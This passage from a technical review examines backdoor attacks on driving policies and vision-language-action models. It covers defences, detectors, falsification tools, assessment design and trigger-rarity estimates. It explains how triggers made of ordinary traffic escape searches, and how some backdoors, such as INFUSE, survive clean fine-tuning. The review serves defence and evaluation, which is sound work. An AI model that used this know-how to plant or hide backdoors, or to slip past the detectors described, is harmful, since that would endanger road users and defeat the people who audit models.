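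That number is less impressive than it looks, because by the same formula, 90 samples drawn at random from the whole dataset, without clustering, would include at least one poisoned sample 99% of the time. The calculation also uses the poisoned share of each group, which a real defender would not know. Clustering could help more at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, where random inspection would need about 4,600 samples for the same 99% chance. It could also help the reviewer recognise the attack, since fifty nearly identical clips of a braking car are more suspicious than one. The study assumes that reviewers will recognise a malicious pattern, but did not test this with people.

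None of these checks on paths would catch the vanishing-rider attack by Shuai and colleagues, because the attacker changes the video frames but not the recorded actions. A developer would have to check whether objects in the video disappear without a cause.

### Weakening the backdoor during training

Chen and colleagues tried two training-time defences against their own attack. The trigger was two cars passing the ego vehicle simultaneously. They assumed that the defender controls training but does not know which episodes are poisoned.

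The first defence smooths the recorded actions by replacing each one with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours in time. For example, an average with equal weights turns one step of full braking between two steps of none into three steps of one-third braking. This weakens a sudden target action in the training data.

When the target action was braking, smoothing cut the mission failure rate from 100% to 21% on the easy map and to 24% and 31% on the two harder ones. A clean policy never failed on the easy map but failed about a fifth of drives on the others, so many of the remaining failures on the harder maps may have been ordinary driving errors. With smoothing, the car still drove worse than it did under a clean policy, with an average reward of 319 on the easy map compared with 388.

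When the target action was a left turn, the policy failed every drive on every map, with or without smoothing. Chen and colleagues suggest that a turn combines steering and speed in a way that smoothing does not undo. Weakening the action probably also helps less with a left turn than with braking, because a car that turns less sharply may still hit the roadside, while one that brakes less sharply can still finish its route.

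Smoothing also weakens genuine emergency braking in the clean recordings, but the paper gives no results for the smoothed policy on drives without the trigger.

The second defence, DP-SGD, changes the training algorithm. At each step, training computes a gradient $g_i$ for each example, which is the direction in which to move the parameters to reduce the error on that example. DP-SGD shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$ and adds random noise to the sum over a batch of $B$ examples:

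$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

Researchers developed differentially private training to protect privacy by keeping any one person's data from visibly affecting a model. It can weaken a backdoor if the poisoned examples produce unusually large gradients.

With DP-SGD, the policy failed 100% of drives for both target actions on all three maps. The reward for the left turn on the easy map rose only from 7 to 15, so the car got slightly further before it turned and hit the roadside. Chen and colleagues explain that their poisoned examples do not produce abnormal gradients, so DP-SGD had little to clip. The poisoned examples also make up a tenth of the dataset and pull the parameters in the same direction, while the random noise largely averages out over many steps. A lower clipping limit or more noise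 might suppress the backdoor, but would also suppress rare behaviours the policy should learn, such as stopping for a school bus.

Messaoud and colleagues also tried disturbing the training by hiding part of the input at random. The most effective version hid each surrounding vehicle with a probability of 75%. With 10% of scenes poisoned, the model's predictions were on average 7.5 metres from the attacker's false path, only about a metre closer than those of a model trained without the trigger. The error on clean scenes grew by roughly ten centimetres. With 30% poisoned, the model still learned the backdoor, and hiding vehicles moved its predictions only 0.8 metres further from the false path.

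This method would be risky for a driving policy. If the training software hides a car that the recorded driver braked for, the policy learns to brake for no visible reason.

### A guarantee for a simple controller

The only defence here with a mathematical guarantee protects the low-level controllers that Burbano and colleagues attacked in *BADControl*, where the backdoor is a hidden tendency to amplify speed oscillations at one frequency. They first tried regularisation, a standard technique that penalises large values during tuning. The table converts their results from decibels into multiples, so 1.5 means that oscillations at the controlled car's most sensitive frequency become 1.5 times as large.

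| Poisoned controller | Largest amplification | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Lane keeping, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Regularisation did not help the cruise controller with the strongest backdoor. In a PID controller, the penalty applies directly to the constants that determine the command, but in the LQR design it applies to intermediate quantities, so the last step of the calculation can still produce a controller with a sharp resonance. The figures are the best the team found over a wide range of penalties. The heaviest penalties push a PID controller's constants towards zero, which makes it insensitive to both the attacker and the road.

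Their stronger defence chooses the controller for the worst case. Let $K$ be the controller's weights, $L(K)$ its ordinary tuning cost, $\Delta$ the attacker's changes to the data and $\varepsilon$ the largest change to any one recorded value. The engineer solves

$$\min_K \; L(K) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert G_K\rVert_\infty \le \gamma \;\;\text{for every } \Delta \text{ with } \lVert\Delta\rVert_{\max}\le\varepsilon$$

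where $\lVert G_K\rVert_\infty$ is the largest amplification at any frequency and $\gamma$ is the limit the engineer will accept. The reasoning is that if nobody changed any value by more than $\varepsilon$, the true data must lie within $\varepsilon$ of the recorded data. Each possible version of the true data implies a slightly different model of how the car responds to commands. The method finds a set that contains all these models and picks one controller that stays below $\gamma$ for every model in it. That is an infinite number of conditions, but a result from control theory called the matrix S-lemma turns them into a single one that standard software can handle.

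The guarantee holds no matter what the attacker knows or how many recorded values they change, as long as each change is within $\varepsilon$. The LQR cruise controller designed from poisoned data responded to each frequency almost exactly as an unattacked controller did. Burbano and colleagues also say that the attacker could not cause crashes in several simulations with this defence, but they do not say how many simulations they ran.

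The guarantee does not carry over to a large neural policy, partly because the proof treats the car as a linear system. In a linear system, doubling a disturbance doubles the response, so at each frequency, one number can describe how strongly the system amplifies disturbances. A neural policy is not linear, and its response to a car ahead that speeds up and slows down may depend on the weather, the lane markings and everything else in the picture.

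Model size also matters. The LQR cruise controller has only four weights, one for each measurement, so the solver can account for every controller that the altered data might support. Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, and training on the same data can give them very different values. Nobody has a practical way to describe all the policies that slightly different data could have produced.

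The limit on the attacker would also be a poor fit for Chen and colleagues' attack. It bounds the change to each value, which makes sense for false measurements because they have to be small to escape notice. Chen and colleagues' attacker adds whole episodes and replaces a normal action with a hard turn, so an $\varepsilon$ large enough to cover these changes would allow almost any dataset.

### Finding and removing a trigger in a finished model

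A company that downloads a model may never see its training data. It can still try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change that makes the model misbehave in many different scenes:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(s+\delta),\,a^*)\big] + \lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

Here $\delta$ is the candidate trigger, $a^*$ the suspected target action, $\ell$ the distance between the model's output and that action, and $\lambda$ the penalty on large changes. A small patch that works in every scene may be enough to make a backdoored model output $a^*$, whereas a clean model should require a large or scene-specific change. The defender can then add the candidate trigger to ordinary scenes, label them with the correct actions and train the model further until the patch no longer affects its output.

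*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods of this kind for agents trained by reinforcement learning. SHINE reconstructs a patch and retrains the policy to ignore it. BIRD limits the model's internal values during further training, which can remove a backdoor without an exact copy of the trigger. Both need access to the model's parameters, and BIRD also needs clean data.

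A patch suits this kind of search because the defender can paste the same pattern onto any recorded frame and calculate how each pixel affects the output. A trigger made of movement unfolds over many steps, and the policy's reactions change where the cars go next, so the defender has to run a simulation for each candidate. The number of candidates also grows very quickly. A car that chooses among five actions every half second can produce about 10 million sequences in five seconds, and two cars together can produce about 95 trillion.

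Chen and colleagues did not test existing defences for reinforcement-learning agents, including BIRD, against their two-car trigger because they regard these defences as designed for fixed patches. *Plan2Cleanse*, however, lists BIRD and SHINE as also covering triggers made of another agent's behaviour. Testing both defences on a poisoned driving policy would show which view is right.

*PolicyCleanse* (2022) was an early attempt to find triggers that consist of another agent's actions. According to Chen, Chin and colleagues, it trains a second agent to act in ways that lower the suspect agent's reward. If a sequence of actions reliably does this, the suspect agent is trained further to withstand it. *PolicyCleanse* notes that *BackdooRL*, which introduced this kind of backdoor in competitive games, had tested a defence and reported that it did not remove all the planted behaviour.

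*Plan2Cleanse* replaces the second agent with a tree search, the technique that many chess and Go programs use. From a given starting situation, the search tries different actions for the opponent, simulates what follows and explores more of the branches that lower the suspect agent's reward. It replays the most promising sequences to check that they work repeatedly. While the agent is in use, the defence compares the opponent's movements with the triggers it has found. If they match, it plans a safe action by simulating a few steps ahead. The method needs a simulator and the agent's outputs, but not the agent's parameters.

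In a simulated contest between humanoid robots, the search found the trigger more than 99% of the time, and the added planning raised the backdoored agent's win rate from 35% to 53%. In simulated wireless networks with well-hidden triggers, the detection rate was more than 61 percentage points higher than with earlier methods. Chen, Chin and colleagues also ran tests on Atari games, but not on driving.

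*Plan2Cleanse* would be harder to apply to driving because it treats any sequence that causes a low reward as a trigger, and another driver can make a clean policy crash by ramming it. A search for triggers in driving would therefore need to rule out unavoidable crashes, for instance by checking whether a different policy could have avoided the crash. Looking several steps ahead should help find triggers like the one in *BADControl*, where the gap to the next car has to grow before it shrinks.

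Removing a backdoor can be harder than finding it. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe INFUSE, an attack on vision-language-action models for robot arms. It places the backdoor in parts of the model that later training hardly changes, so fine-tuning on clean data may not remove it. Fu, Guo and colleagues also tested a weight-based method against another attack, BadVLA, which still succeeded 99.9% of the time on average.

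### Watching for triggers while the model runs

*TrustVLA*, by Fu and colleagues, monitors a poisoned model's internal computations without changing the model. The model divides each camera image into small squares, and at each layer *TrustVLA* calculates how uncertain the model is about every square. In normal scenes, the uncertainty varies across the image, but in the poisoned models a visible trigger made it nearly uniform. The defence combines this and related measures into one score and compares it with a limit set from clean runs, so the defender does not need an example of the trigger.

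If the score is too high, the defence picks out squares that receive unusual attention in the model's later layers, covers a small group of them and recalculates the score. If the score returns to normal, the defence fills in that area to match its surroundings and passes the repaired image to the model. If no small area explains the score, it reports a failure so that the robot can respond safely.

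On four sets of simulated robot tasks, the BadVLA attack succeeded every time without a defence and in 7.0% of cases on average with *TrustVLA*. With the defence, the robot completed 84% to 98% of its tasks when the trigger was in view, and its success rate on clean images changed by at most slightly more than one percentage point. Compressing the images or adding random noise left the attack's success rate at 100%, probably because the trigger is a clearly visible object that survives both.

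This is a strong result for small visible triggers, but the method could be dangerous on a road. The method covers at most about 6% of the image and assumes that the scene is better without the covered object. If the trigger is a delivery rider, painting the rider out of the image does what the attacker wanted. If it is the movement of two cars, the defence would have to erase real traffic. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a repair for triggers that can't be separated from objects the task depends on, and say the system should then fail safely. A robot arm can usually do that by stopping, but a sudden stop in fast traffic may be what the attacker wants the car to do.

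Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, also examined the model's internal activity, using the Atari game Breakout and triggers designed to look like a normal part of the game. Existing methods for cleaning the input had trouble with these triggers, but the network's internal activity was measurably different when one was present. A classifier trained only on clean play could use this difference to detect them. This is encouraging for detecting triggers made of ordinary traffic, but Breakout is far simpler and more repetitive than a street, where many harmless events are also unusual.

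Backdoors triggered by text require other checks. *AttackVLA* (2025) tested several of these checks on a poisoned model for robot arms. One used a separate language model to judge whether each instruction contained a trigger, but the attack still achieved its target in 54.67% of cases on average. This check can miss triggers that are ordinary phrases, because nothing in the wording marks them as suspicious.

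### Detecting altered camera images

Sahu and colleagues' detector in *AD²* looks for inconsistencies between camera images. It takes the current and previous images from three cameras with overlapping views. One part of the network compares the cameras, and another compares the two moments in time. It then labels the current images as normal or as showing one of the study's three attacks: blur, electromagnetic interference or ghost objects.

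The detector correctly classified all 4,450 test samples, which came from recorded CARLA drives on a different route from the one used in training. It has 1.1 million parameters and takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample, fast enough to check every frame. CyberDet, an existing detector, reached 98.1% with more than 20 times as many parameters.

A perfect score on three known attacks does not show that the detector would detect a new one. Two methods that flag anything unusual, without training on the attacks, caught all the blurred images but none of those with ghost objects, and they wrongly flagged nearly every clean image. The advantage of *AD²* therefore seems to come largely from training on the same kinds of distortion.

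The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. There were no false alarms in 1,780 clean test samples, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames per second. Sahu and colleagues propose that the car could switch to a backup controller or stop after an alarm, but they left this for later work, so the closed-loop effect on driving is unknown.

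*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect attacks and repair the input. The system reconstructs each image block by block and measures the errors. Errors concentrated in one place suggest a patch, which the system covers in grey. If the errors are spread across the image, they suggest faint noise, so the system adds words to the text instruction to draw the model's attention back to the scene. The main tests used Dolphins, the model that answers questions about driving.

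The detector classified 71.9% of driving images correctly. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 73.9%. The abstract reports an overall improvement of 4.89%, but it gets this figure by adding the gains in answer quality from two separate tests, 1.06 points for attacks spread across the image and 3.83 points for patches, so it is not the average gain on either test.

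The smaller gain is weak evidence of a defence. Across the five levels of attack strength, the largest improvement was 1.8 points, on clean images. At the strongest level, the improvement was 0.9 points, and the score for questions about traffic lights fell from 59.0 to 54.8. The gain against patches is more convincing because it was only half a point on clean images and 2.8 to 6.4 points on attacked ones.

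Speed is another obstacle. The system processed 0.44 frames per second when complete and 0.46 without the added words, so a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 30 metres between frames. Peng and colleagues measured the quality of written answers, not driving, so even the gain against patches may not make planned paths safer.

### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who knows how a detector works can look for an attack that misleads both the detector and the driving model. Sahu and colleagues did not test such an attack, but they argue that it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background noise would disturb. The argument is reasonable for blur and interference, but not for ghost objects, which the attacker adds directly to the pixels.

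Peng and colleagues describe CADA, the main attack in their tests of *NutVLM*, as adaptive. CADA is tailored to driving models that answer in words, but other researchers published it earlier as a general attack that did not target *NutVLM*. The tests therefore do not show what an attacker who knows the defence could do. Fu and colleagues treat attackers with such knowledge as a boundary case for *TrustVLA*. For example, someone who can poison the model could try to train it so that its uncertainty still varies across the image when the trigger appears.

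*PolicyCleanse* reports tests with adaptive attacks, though on reinforcement-learning agents outside driving. Messaoud and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may get around their own defences, as has happened repeatedly in other fields. Researchers could test this for pixel attacks without new equipment, because they already have both the driving model and the detector and can run the attacker's search against the two together.

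## How an assessment for backdoors is designed and what it can show

An assessment for backdoors can either measure a known backdoor or search for an unknown one. A researcher who has planted a backdoor knows its trigger and wants to measure how reliably it works and how well it stays hidden. This is a controlled experiment, and it gives a definite answer if it is well designed. A carmaker or test laboratory that receives a finished model doesn't know what the trigger is, or whether there is one, and has to search for it. If the search finds a backdoor, the answer is definite, but if it finds nothing, the model may still have one.

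### Measuring a backdoor whose trigger is known

An assessment starts with a threat model, which determines how the researcher may build the poisoned model. If the supposed attacker is a data supplier who can only edit recordings, the researcher should edit recordings and then train with the developer's ordinary code. An experiment in which the attacker also controls the training, as in Huang and colleagues' work on robot arms, would overstate what such a supplier could do. The threat model should also state which outcomes count as harm, because a test that measures only swerving would pass a model that brakes hard on an open motorway.

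The researcher then trains a clean model and a poisoned one in the same way, and drives both in three kinds of situation:

| Situation | What the clean model shows | What the poisoned model shows |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | How well such a model normally drives | Whether poisoning alone makes it drive worse |
| Trigger | Whether the trigger is difficult for any model | Whether the backdoor works |
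| Near-trigger | Whether similar situations are difficult for any model | Whether the backdoor activates by mistake |

Let $f$ be the failure rate in each case. The effect of the backdoor itself is

$$E = \big(f_{\text{poisoned, trigger}} - f_{\text{poisoned, none}}\big) - \big(f_{\text{clean, trigger}} - f_{\text{clean, none}}\big)$$

The second bracket subtracts any extra failures that the trigger would cause without a backdoor. Chen and colleagues report three of these four rates, but not the one for the clean policy with the trigger. On the medium map, their poisoned policy failed 34% of normal drives and 73% of drives with the trigger, in which one car braked and another overtook. The clean policy failed 23% of normal drives. If it had failed 43% of drives with the trigger, about half of the poisoned policy's 39-point rise would not have been due to the backdoor.

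This gap matters less for their strongest result, the rise from 0% to 100% with simultaneous passing on the easy map. On that map, a policy trained with negative examples completed every drive when the cars performed an incomplete version of the manoeuvre, so the cars' presence alone did not make the route hard. Burbano and colleagues did run the missing test for cruise control, and their clean controllers never crashed.

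Near-triggers are harder to choose. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes an attack on object detectors that uses the spatial relation between two objects as its trigger. It reports that the backdoor activated in 0.47% to 3.92% of video frames in which the objects did not meet the trigger's conditions. In the video with the most unusual results, the false activations occurred in frames that almost met the conditions, and the attack failed in frames that only just met them. A tester who picks near-triggers well away from this boundary will therefore underestimate both kinds of error.

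A trigger may also be present only part of the time. Shuai and colleagues scored their vanishing-rider attack under two rules. The strict rule required the rider to appear in all four frames the model uses as context, while the loose rule also allowed the rider to appear in only some of them. The backdoor activated more reliably under the strict rule. A single success rate that combines full and partial appearances would depend on how many partial appearances the test contained.

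The test drives should be closed-loop and include all the software that would run in the car. Wong and colleagues argue for this when testing adversarial patches, and they used the CARLA Leaderboard's standard measures so that other researchers could repeat the tests on other agents. The same reasoning applies to backdoors, because a navigation rule that stops a patch from steering a car out of its lane might also stop a planted swerve, and a test of the model alone would miss this.

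Both models should also drive in the same traffic. If the simulator starts each pair of drives from identical conditions, a difference in outcome is less likely to arise because one model had an easier drive.

### Why one trained model is not enough

Training starts from random parameters and processes the data in random order, so two models trained on identical data can drive differently. Driving one model many times measures that model precisely but shows nothing about this variation. If a researcher trains $K$ models and drives each one $M$ times, the standard error of the average failure rate is roughly

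$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{f(1-f)}{KM}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the failure rate between trained models. Suppose the average failure rate is 20% and $\sigma$ is 10 percentage points. A hundred drives with one model give a standard error of about 11 points. Twenty drives with each of five models give 6 points for the same number of drives.

Chen and colleagues averaged 100 drives for each result. That is enough to show that a particular policy fails whenever the trigger appears. It is weaker evidence that poisoning made normal driving slightly worse, or of other small differences, because two clean policies might differ by as much.

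### What the usual measures count and what they hide

| Measure | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mission violation rate (or mission failure rate) | Drives in which the car does not safely reach its destination | Whether it crashed or just stopped, and whether it performed the target action |
| Displacement error | Average distance from a reference path | A brief but dangerous swerve |
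| Collision rate | Drives or plans that end in a collision | Near misses, lane departures and how hard the impact was |
| False activation rate | Situations without the full trigger in which the target action occurs | How the tester chose those situations |

Displacement error is usually the average distance

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \cdots + d_T}{T}$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between the car and its reference position at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. A car that strays three metres into the oncoming lane for 10 steps out of 100, and otherwise follows the reference exactly, scores 0.3 metres. A car that stays in its lane but runs five metres behind the reference scores 5 metres, although it may be perfectly safe.

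Chen and colleagues measured the poisoned policy's error against a clean policy's path. With simultaneous passing on the easy map, the error was 107 metres. The poisoned car hit the roadside early, and the distance kept growing as the clean policy's car drove on, so the figure mostly shows how much of the route was left rather than how far the car swerved.

Displacement error can still reveal effects of a trigger that mission failures do not. On the hard map, the poisoned behaviour-cloning policy failed about as many drives with the trigger as without it, but its displacement error rose from 1.7 to 20.1 metres, so the trigger evidently changed how the car drove.

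A collision rate depends on what else is on the road. In the lane-keeping tests by Burbano and colleagues, the poisoned car crossed the line by up to 62% of its width, or about 1.3 metres. With no other car in the lane it entered, the collision rate would have been zero. They instead measured the share of the car's width that crossed the line, which leaves out drift within the lane. They set the disturbance to the level at which the clean car just touched the line, so that car scored 0% even though the disturbance had made it drift about 0.76 metres from the lane centre. Under the same disturbance, the backdoor increased the drift to about 2.05 metres, nearly three times as much.

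Collision rates also leave out harm that an open-loop test can't produce. Shuai and colleagues counted a plan as unsafe if it continued forward when the car should have given way, rather than measuring collisions. This substitute is sensible because it ignores scenes where driving on is correct, but a real car might still have braked a moment later.

False activation rates need a clear unit, because a small rate per frame can still be a large rate per encounter with a near-trigger. If a backdoor activates by mistake in 3.92% of near-trigger frames and the errors are independent, a near-trigger that lasts for 20 frames will activate it at least once 55% of the time. Errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent, so the real figure is probably lower. Chen and colleagues' version of this measure counts failed drives instead of target actions, so it also includes ordinary driving errors.

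A measure of attack success is useful only with a control. In DERAIL's tests, a random patch succeeded about half the time because the study counted any fall in the driving score as a success.

### Searching with an automated adversary

An assessor who doesn't know the trigger can use falsification, an automated search for situations in which a system breaks a stated safety requirement. *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, by Song, Ozmen and colleagues, describes Acero, a falsification tool for driving software. Acero controls one car near the vehicle under test and looks for manoeuvres that make that vehicle leave its lane, enter a forbidden area or come too close to something.

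Acero states these requirements in temporal logic. For example, a car that follows another must satisfy

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{TTC} > \tau)$$

Here TTC is the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed), $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", and $\tau$ is a driver's reaction time plus the time the car needs to stop. Acero tries different throttle, brake and steering commands for the adversary's car and keeps those that reduce the margin by which the car under test meets the requirement. The adversary's car has to obey seven constraints, including traffic signals, safe following distances and a ban on hitting other vehicles. Without them, ramming the car under test could count as a successful attack.

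The method is good at finding ordinary weaknesses. In the CARLA simulator, Song and colleagues found 219 successful attacks on openpilot and 122 on Autoware, another open-source driving system. These fell into 28 types, and 73.3% of the attacks caused a collision with another vehicle, a pedestrian or an object. In one, a car braked in front of openpilot, blocked the camera's view of a bend for about a second, and then turned away. Openpilot drove straight on into a wall. Nobody had planted that behaviour, so a failure found by such a search is not in itself evidence of a backdoor.

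Burbano and colleagues tested their two poisoned cruise controllers with Acero, which controlled the lead car while an innocent car drove between it and the victim. They ran Acero 30 times per controller, for more than 15 hours each. Acero found no crash with the LQR controller and one with the PID controller, although the hardest trigger manoeuvres had made both controllers crash every time. The researchers don't report the same search on the clean controllers, so it isn't clear whether the single crash involved the backdoor.

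### Why reducing the time to collision misses the trigger

In this experiment, Acero searched only one step ahead. At each step it simulated several combinations of throttle and brake and chose the one that gave the shortest time to collision. The trigger requires the time to collision to rise before it falls, so the search rejected the necessary moves.

Suppose the victim is 20 metres behind the innocent car and closing at 1 metre per second, which gives a time to collision of 20 seconds. If the lead car brakes, the innocent car slows, the closing speed rises to about 1.5 metres per second, and the time to collision falls to about 13 seconds. If the lead car accelerates, the innocent car speeds up and the gap starts to widen, so the formula no longer predicts a collision. The search therefore selects braking for the lead car.

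It makes the same choice at the next step, and all three cars slow down together. The poisoned controller can usually handle this, because a steady slowdown contains little of the oscillation that the controller amplifies. To cause a crash, the lead car has to accelerate, let the victim fall behind, and then brake while the victim is still speeding up to close the gap.

A search that looked further ahead could accept a temporary rise, but it would need more simulations. With five possible actions every half second, a one-step search for a 12-second manoeuvre needs 5 × 24 = 120 short simulations, while an exhaustive search would have to check $5^{24}$ sequences, or about 60 quadrillion. *Plan2Cleanse* uses a tree search, which looks further ahead than a one-step search without checking every sequence.

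A tester could also restrict the search to one family of manoeuvres. Trying 20 rhythms at five strengths takes only 100 runs and would probably expose this backdoor. But the tester would first have to suspect that the trigger is a rhythm, and those runs would miss a backdoor that responds to two cars passing.

An engineer with white-box access to a controller this simple can skip the search for manoeuvres. Given the controller's parameters and a model of the car, standard software can calculate how strongly the system amplifies each frequency. The poisoned LQR cruise controller amplified one frequency about fivefold, which should stand out. No comparable calculation exists for a large neural policy, so an assessor has to rely much more on driving tests.

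### Adversarial traffic for UniAD and VAD

Newer platforms apply this kind of search to end-to-end policies. In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) tested UniAD and VAD, two widely studied open models that plan a path from camera images. The platform uses MetaDrive to simulate traffic and a generative model to turn each simulated scene into realistic camera images. The car in MetaDrive then follows the driving model's planned path, making the test closed-loop.

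Each test has two rounds. In the first, the other vehicles repeat their movements from a real recording, and the platform records the path that the tested model drives. Before the second round, a prediction model proposes 32 paths for an adversarial vehicle. The platform gives each path $i$ the score

$$\text{Score}_i = p_i \cdot c_i^{\,w_c}\cdot e^{-w_j J_i}, \qquad c_i = \gamma^{\,t_c-1}$$

and the vehicle drives the path with the highest one. Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that a real driver would take the path, $t_c$ is the first time step at which it collides with the tested car's recorded path, and $J_i$ measures abrupt changes in acceleration. The constant $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and $w_c$ and $w_j$ are weights. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a collision at step 5 gives $c_i = 0.66$ and one at step 30 gives 0.05.

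The table shows the results on 500 segments of recorded Waymo traffic. The driving score combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort with the share of the route completed.

| Model | Traffic | Segments completed | Average share of route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Recorded | 86.7% | 90.5% | 0.683 |
| UniAD | Adversarial | 39.8% | 67.9% | 0.356 |
| VAD | Recorded | 80.6% | 84.8% | 0.615 |
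| VAD | Adversarial | 40.8% | 64.8% | 0.340 |

Both models clearly drive much worse when another vehicle heads for their path. It is less clear how much of the drop is due to flaws in the models. Geng and colleagues filter out implausible and jerky movements, but they don't check whether a good driver could have avoided each collision.

This platform is unlikely to find a planted trigger made of harmless movements. Two cars that pass the tested car at a safe distance never collide with its recorded path, so their paths score close to zero and the platform does not choose them. The tested car's reaction could not change these scores, because the platform computes them from the first round, before the adversarial vehicle has done anything new. The platform also favours movements that real drivers often make, which makes it less likely to choose a trigger that an attacker picked because it is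 rare.

A visual trigger, such as a particular symbol on a van, would probably not appear either, because the image generator draws vehicles and lane markings from their positions and takes the weather and street scene from text and an earlier image. The generated images also lose detail that the models use. UniAD's score for detecting objects (mean average precision) was 37.9 on original nuScenes images and 18.5 on generated versions, so even a trigger that the generator did draw might not be recognisable.

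A search for backdoors needs a different objective. Instead of looking for danger, it could look for harmless situations in which the delivered model disagrees sharply with an independently trained one:

$$\max_{s\,\in\,\text{harmless}}\;\lVert \pi_{\text{delivered}}(s)-\pi_{\text{reference}}(s)\rVert$$

A sudden left turn while two cars pass normally would score highly. Nobody has tested this method on the driving backdoors described here. It also has weaknesses, since two clean models may disagree about when to change lanes, and a reference model trained on the same poisoned data may share the backdoor.

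### What 30 runs without a crash can establish

If each run has an independent probability $p$ of finding a crash, the probability of finding none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

For larger numbers of runs, $3/n$ is a good approximation. Acero's 30 runs without a crash on the LQR controller are therefore compatible with a true crash rate of nearly 10%. The PID controller's one crash in 30 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 15%.

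The calculation bounds only how often Acero would find a crash from starting conditions similar to those the tester sampled. It does not bound how often the controller crashes when someone performs the trigger, which it did every time with the harder manoeuvres. Running Acero 3,000 times without a crash would lower the bound to 0.1%, but the bound still would not cover manoeuvres that the search never chooses.

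Ordinary test driving has the same limitation. If a developer's cars complete 10,000 varied drives without sudden, unexplained braking, the developer can conclude that such braking happens on fewer than about 0.03% of similar drives. But if none of those drives included the trigger, they provide no information about the backdoor.

### How rare is a rare trigger?

The more often a trigger occurs by chance, the more likely normal driving is to expose the backdoor. Chen and colleagues estimated how often three triggers occur using NGSIM, a set of vehicle movements that the US Department of Transportation recorded at four sites in 2005 and 2006. Two cars passing a third at the same time made up 0.130% of passing events. They put the other two triggers at 0.100% for passing with overtaking and 0.065% for braking with overtaking, and concluded that none of the three is common in everyday traffic.

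At 0.130%, the number of passing events needed for a 95% chance of meeting at least one simultaneous pass is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0013)} \approx 2{,}300$$

Suppose other cars pass a test car 20 times an hour. It would then need about 115 hours to reach 2,300 passes, and would meet a simultaneous pass about once every 38 hours on average. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would meet

$$1{,}000 \times 20 \times 0.0013 = 26$$

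simultaneous passes an hour, and would reach 2,300 passes in about seven minutes. A trigger can thus be rare for one driver and routine for a fleet.

If each of those events activated the backdoor, 26 cars an hour would suddenly turn left with no attacker nearby. Many people could be hurt, and the developer would notice on the first day. This would undermine the claim that the trigger keeps the backdoor hidden after a large deployment, although a small test programme could still miss the backdoor.

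But the estimate is too rough to support either conclusion firmly. The search of NGSIM looked for two vehicles that appeared together at a set distance ahead, in the lanes on either side, within a 10-second window. The simulator test was stricter, because each attacking car had to reach a small target area at the right time. The search matched the other triggers even less closely. For braking with overtaking, it checked whether a car stayed about the same distance ahead for three seconds, which can happen without anyone braking or overtaking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no natural denominator for these two triggers and used the one for simultaneous passing.

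They also drew only 50,000 records from the dataset and do not say how many events they found. A frequency of 0.130% requires at least about 770 passing events, in which case one would have matched and the 95% range for the true frequency would run from about 0.003% to 0.7%. More matches would narrow the range, but readers cannot calculate it without the counts.

More importantly, the study did not test whether natural passing events activate the backdoor. They might activate it less often than the calculation assumes, because the cars' timing and positions would differ from those in the poisoned episodes. The fleet would have 2.6 activations an hour if one natural event in ten were similar enough to those episodes, but only about one every 38 hours if one in a thousand were. At the lower rate, the developer might dismiss the first few as ordinary faults.

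The backdoor could also respond to more events than the estimate includes, since it worked over a wide range of passing speeds in the tests by Chen and colleagues. If the policy has learned an arrangement of cars instead of a passing manoeuvre, two cars driving side by side ahead of it might trigger the backdoor, and that is probably much more common than a simultaneous pass.

A developer could settle this by searching its existing fleet recordings for unusual arrangements of several cars, recreating them in a simulator and checking what the policy does. This would also cover rare traffic more cheaply than waiting for test cars to encounter it, but it can find only triggers that have already occurred by chance.

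### Red-team exercises with deliberately backdoored models

The best test of a search for backdoors would be to run it on models whose backdoors someone else knows. In this red-team exercise, one team trains a mixture of clean and backdoored models, and a second team examines them without knowing which is which.

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the largest programme of this kind, called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on 19,264 models, about half of which contained a backdoor. Research teams developed their detectors using some labelled models. The US standards agency NIST then ran the detectors on hidden models, using computers without network access, so the teams could not see the answers or adjust their methods by hand.

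Most of the models classified images, text or computer files, but 1,912 were reinforcement-learning agents. The 240 models closest to driving controlled a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a target and avoid an obstacle. The robot sensed other moving objects with simulated lidar. If these objects flanked or followed it in a certain way, the backdoored robot drove at the obstacle instead. In another group of agents, the trigger was a pattern of ordinary obstacles that could also occur by chance. Both triggers resemble a traffic trigger because the attacker changes the surroundings without tampering with the sensor signal.

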